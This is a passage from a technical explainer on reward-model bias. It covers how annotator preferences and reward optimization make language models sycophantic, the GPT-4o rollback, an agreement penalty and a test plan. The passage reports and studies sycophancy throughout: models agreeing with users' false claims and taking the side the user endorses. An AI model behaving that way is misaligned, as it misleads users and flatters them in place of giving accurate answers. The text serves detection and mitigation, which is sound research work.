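If the Bradley-Terry model fits only roughly, B must exceed ε / (δ(1 − δ)) to guarantee a gap. Here ε is the average error in the predicted win probabilities on mixed pairs, and those probabilities all lie between δ and 1 − δ. With an average error of two percentage points and probabilities between 10% and 90%, the threshold is 0.22, which corresponds to a 55.5% win rate.

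A positive B means annotators favour the user's side, whichever side that is. A reward model can therefore treat arguments for and against rent control equally when the prompt is neutral, yet favour the side the user endorses when the prompt states one. Balancing the dataset between the two sides would not prevent this.

### Experiments and a deployed case

Shapira and colleagues measured how common such gaps are using factual questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the assistant with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 responses with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate, then scored them with three public reward models. The supportive responses scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. This proportion was similar for all three reward models, which ranged from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

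The researchers then used the reward model to select the best of N responses from a separate language model. As N increased, the chosen response became more likely to agree with the user on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less likely to agree on the other prompts. The language model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

The reward models favoured correcting the user on most prompts, so the experiment doesn't show that optimization makes every answer more sycophantic. The two sets of instructions may have produced answers in different styles, and the researchers did not control for length or warmth. In one of their prompt templates, the user suggests the correct answer. If those prompts were counted, part of the measured preference for agreement was justified, because the user was right.

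The best-known case in a deployed model is OpenAI's GPT-4o. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update that had made the model sycophantic. According to Shapira and colleagues, OpenAI attributed the regression to giving short-term preference signals too much weight in post-training. Those signals would include users' immediate reactions to responses, but the fault OpenAI describes is the weight it gave them. The case is consistent with the mechanism, but it doesn't show how much of the change came from bias in the feedback and how much from stronger optimization.

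### Subtracting the bias from the reward

If a developer can't remove the bias from the labels, she can subtract it from the reward. Shapira and colleagues look for the policy closest to the ordinary optimized one, as measured by KL divergence, that agrees with false claims no more often than the starting model did. The solution is to train on

r(x, y) − λ · A(x, y)

for prompts that contain a false claim, where A is 1 if the response agrees and 0 if it does not. The penalty λ is (1/β) · log(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative, where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(β·r) over agreeing and correcting responses. In the example with a constant gap of 0.5, λ is 0.5 and the share of agreeing responses stays at 20%.

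They did not test the penalty, but they cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. A is hard to measure because users often imply their views, and a response can endorse a view by what it leaves out. A language model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

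Adapting the penalty to stance raises another problem, because a disputed question has no false side to penalize. The developer could subtract the measured offset from whichever side it favours, but holding the pro share at its starting level would preserve any existing imbalance. A language model that argued the pro side in 70% of its answers would continue to do so.

### A test plan

Standard benchmarks will probably not reveal a stance offset. The seven that Liu and colleagues used to evaluate their models cover qualities such as correctness, safety, instruction-following and resistance to superficial style. Going by their descriptions, none tests whether one side of a dispute scores higher than the other. The four tests below do this directly. The numbers are illustrative, and developers should set their own thresholds before seeing any results.

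| Test | Pass | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Stance-swapped pairs | On every question, the two sides' average scores differ by less than a tenth of the usual gap between an original and a good revision | One side leads on a question, even if leads on other questions cancel it out |
| Revision pairs from unseen topics | Accuracy is close to that on familiar topics, similar for pro and con texts, and well above a rule that picks the longer text | Accuracy drops sharply, differs between the sides, or matches the length rule |
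| Results by annotator viewpoint | The reward model agrees with pro and con annotators about equally often | It agrees with one camp much more often |
| Best-of-N | The share of chosen responses on each side stays level as N grows, while quality improves | The share drifts towards one side, or towards taking no position when the user asked for an argument |

**Stance-swapped pairs.** This test measures the offset that same-stance training does not constrain. TwinViews is a convenient first check, but it contains short statements without prompts, and a developer would need raters from both camps to confirm that the statements in each pair are equally good. For arguments and full responses, she can use originals or corrected rewrites that both camps have judged equally good. Score scales differ between reward models, so it helps to express the offset relative to the gap between the same model's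 scores for an original and a good revision.

The tester should then add the user's opinion to the prompt. Let D₊ be the pro response's reward minus the con response's reward when the user is pro, and D₋ the same difference when the user is con. The stance effect is (D₊ + D₋)/2, and the effect of agreeing with the user is (D₊ − D₋)/2. For example, if D₊ is 0.7 and D₋ is −0.3, the stance effect is 0.2 and the agreement effect is 0.5. On disputed questions, both effects should be close to zero.

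**Revision pairs from unseen topics.** The developer withholds whole questions from training, as the Kialo researchers withheld debate categories. With 1,000 pairs on each side and accuracy around 75%, the difference in accuracy between the sides has a margin of error of about four percentage points. She should also compare the average score gaps, which can differ even when accuracy does not. A reward model trained only on controlled pairs may well pass this test but fail the first.

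**Results by annotator viewpoint.** The developer surveys new annotators' opinions, has them label a set of test pairs, and reports the reward model's accuracy separately for each camp, because a pooled figure can hide a failure. If the model agrees with pro annotators 70% of the time and with con annotators 45%, its accuracy on a pool that is 80% pro and 20% con is 65%, which looks unremarkable. On same-stance pairs, accuracy should be similar for both camps and close to the rate at which annotators agree with one another. On mixed-stance pairs, the camps will often choose opposite responses, so no model can match both, but a model that consistently matches one camp's choices is a sign of trouble. Pairs on which the camps agree should have their own accuracy figure, since disagreement between the camps can't explain errors on them.

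**Best-of-N.** The first three tests use texts that the developer chose, while best-of-N selection can turn up the rare responses that dominate under strong optimization. She generates a large batch of responses to each neutral prompt, draws random subsets of 1, 4, 16 and 64, and records the stance of the top-scoring response in each. With 500 prompts, the share of top-scoring responses on one side has a margin of error of about four points. If that share rises from 50% at N = 1 to 62% at N = 16, the reward model is selecting for stance, unless annotators from both camps agree that the winning side's responses were better. Repeating the test with prompts that contain a false claim checks for sycophancy. Best-of-N can choose only among responses the language model already produces, so if the developer plans to use reinforcement learning, she should measure the same shares again on the trained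 model.
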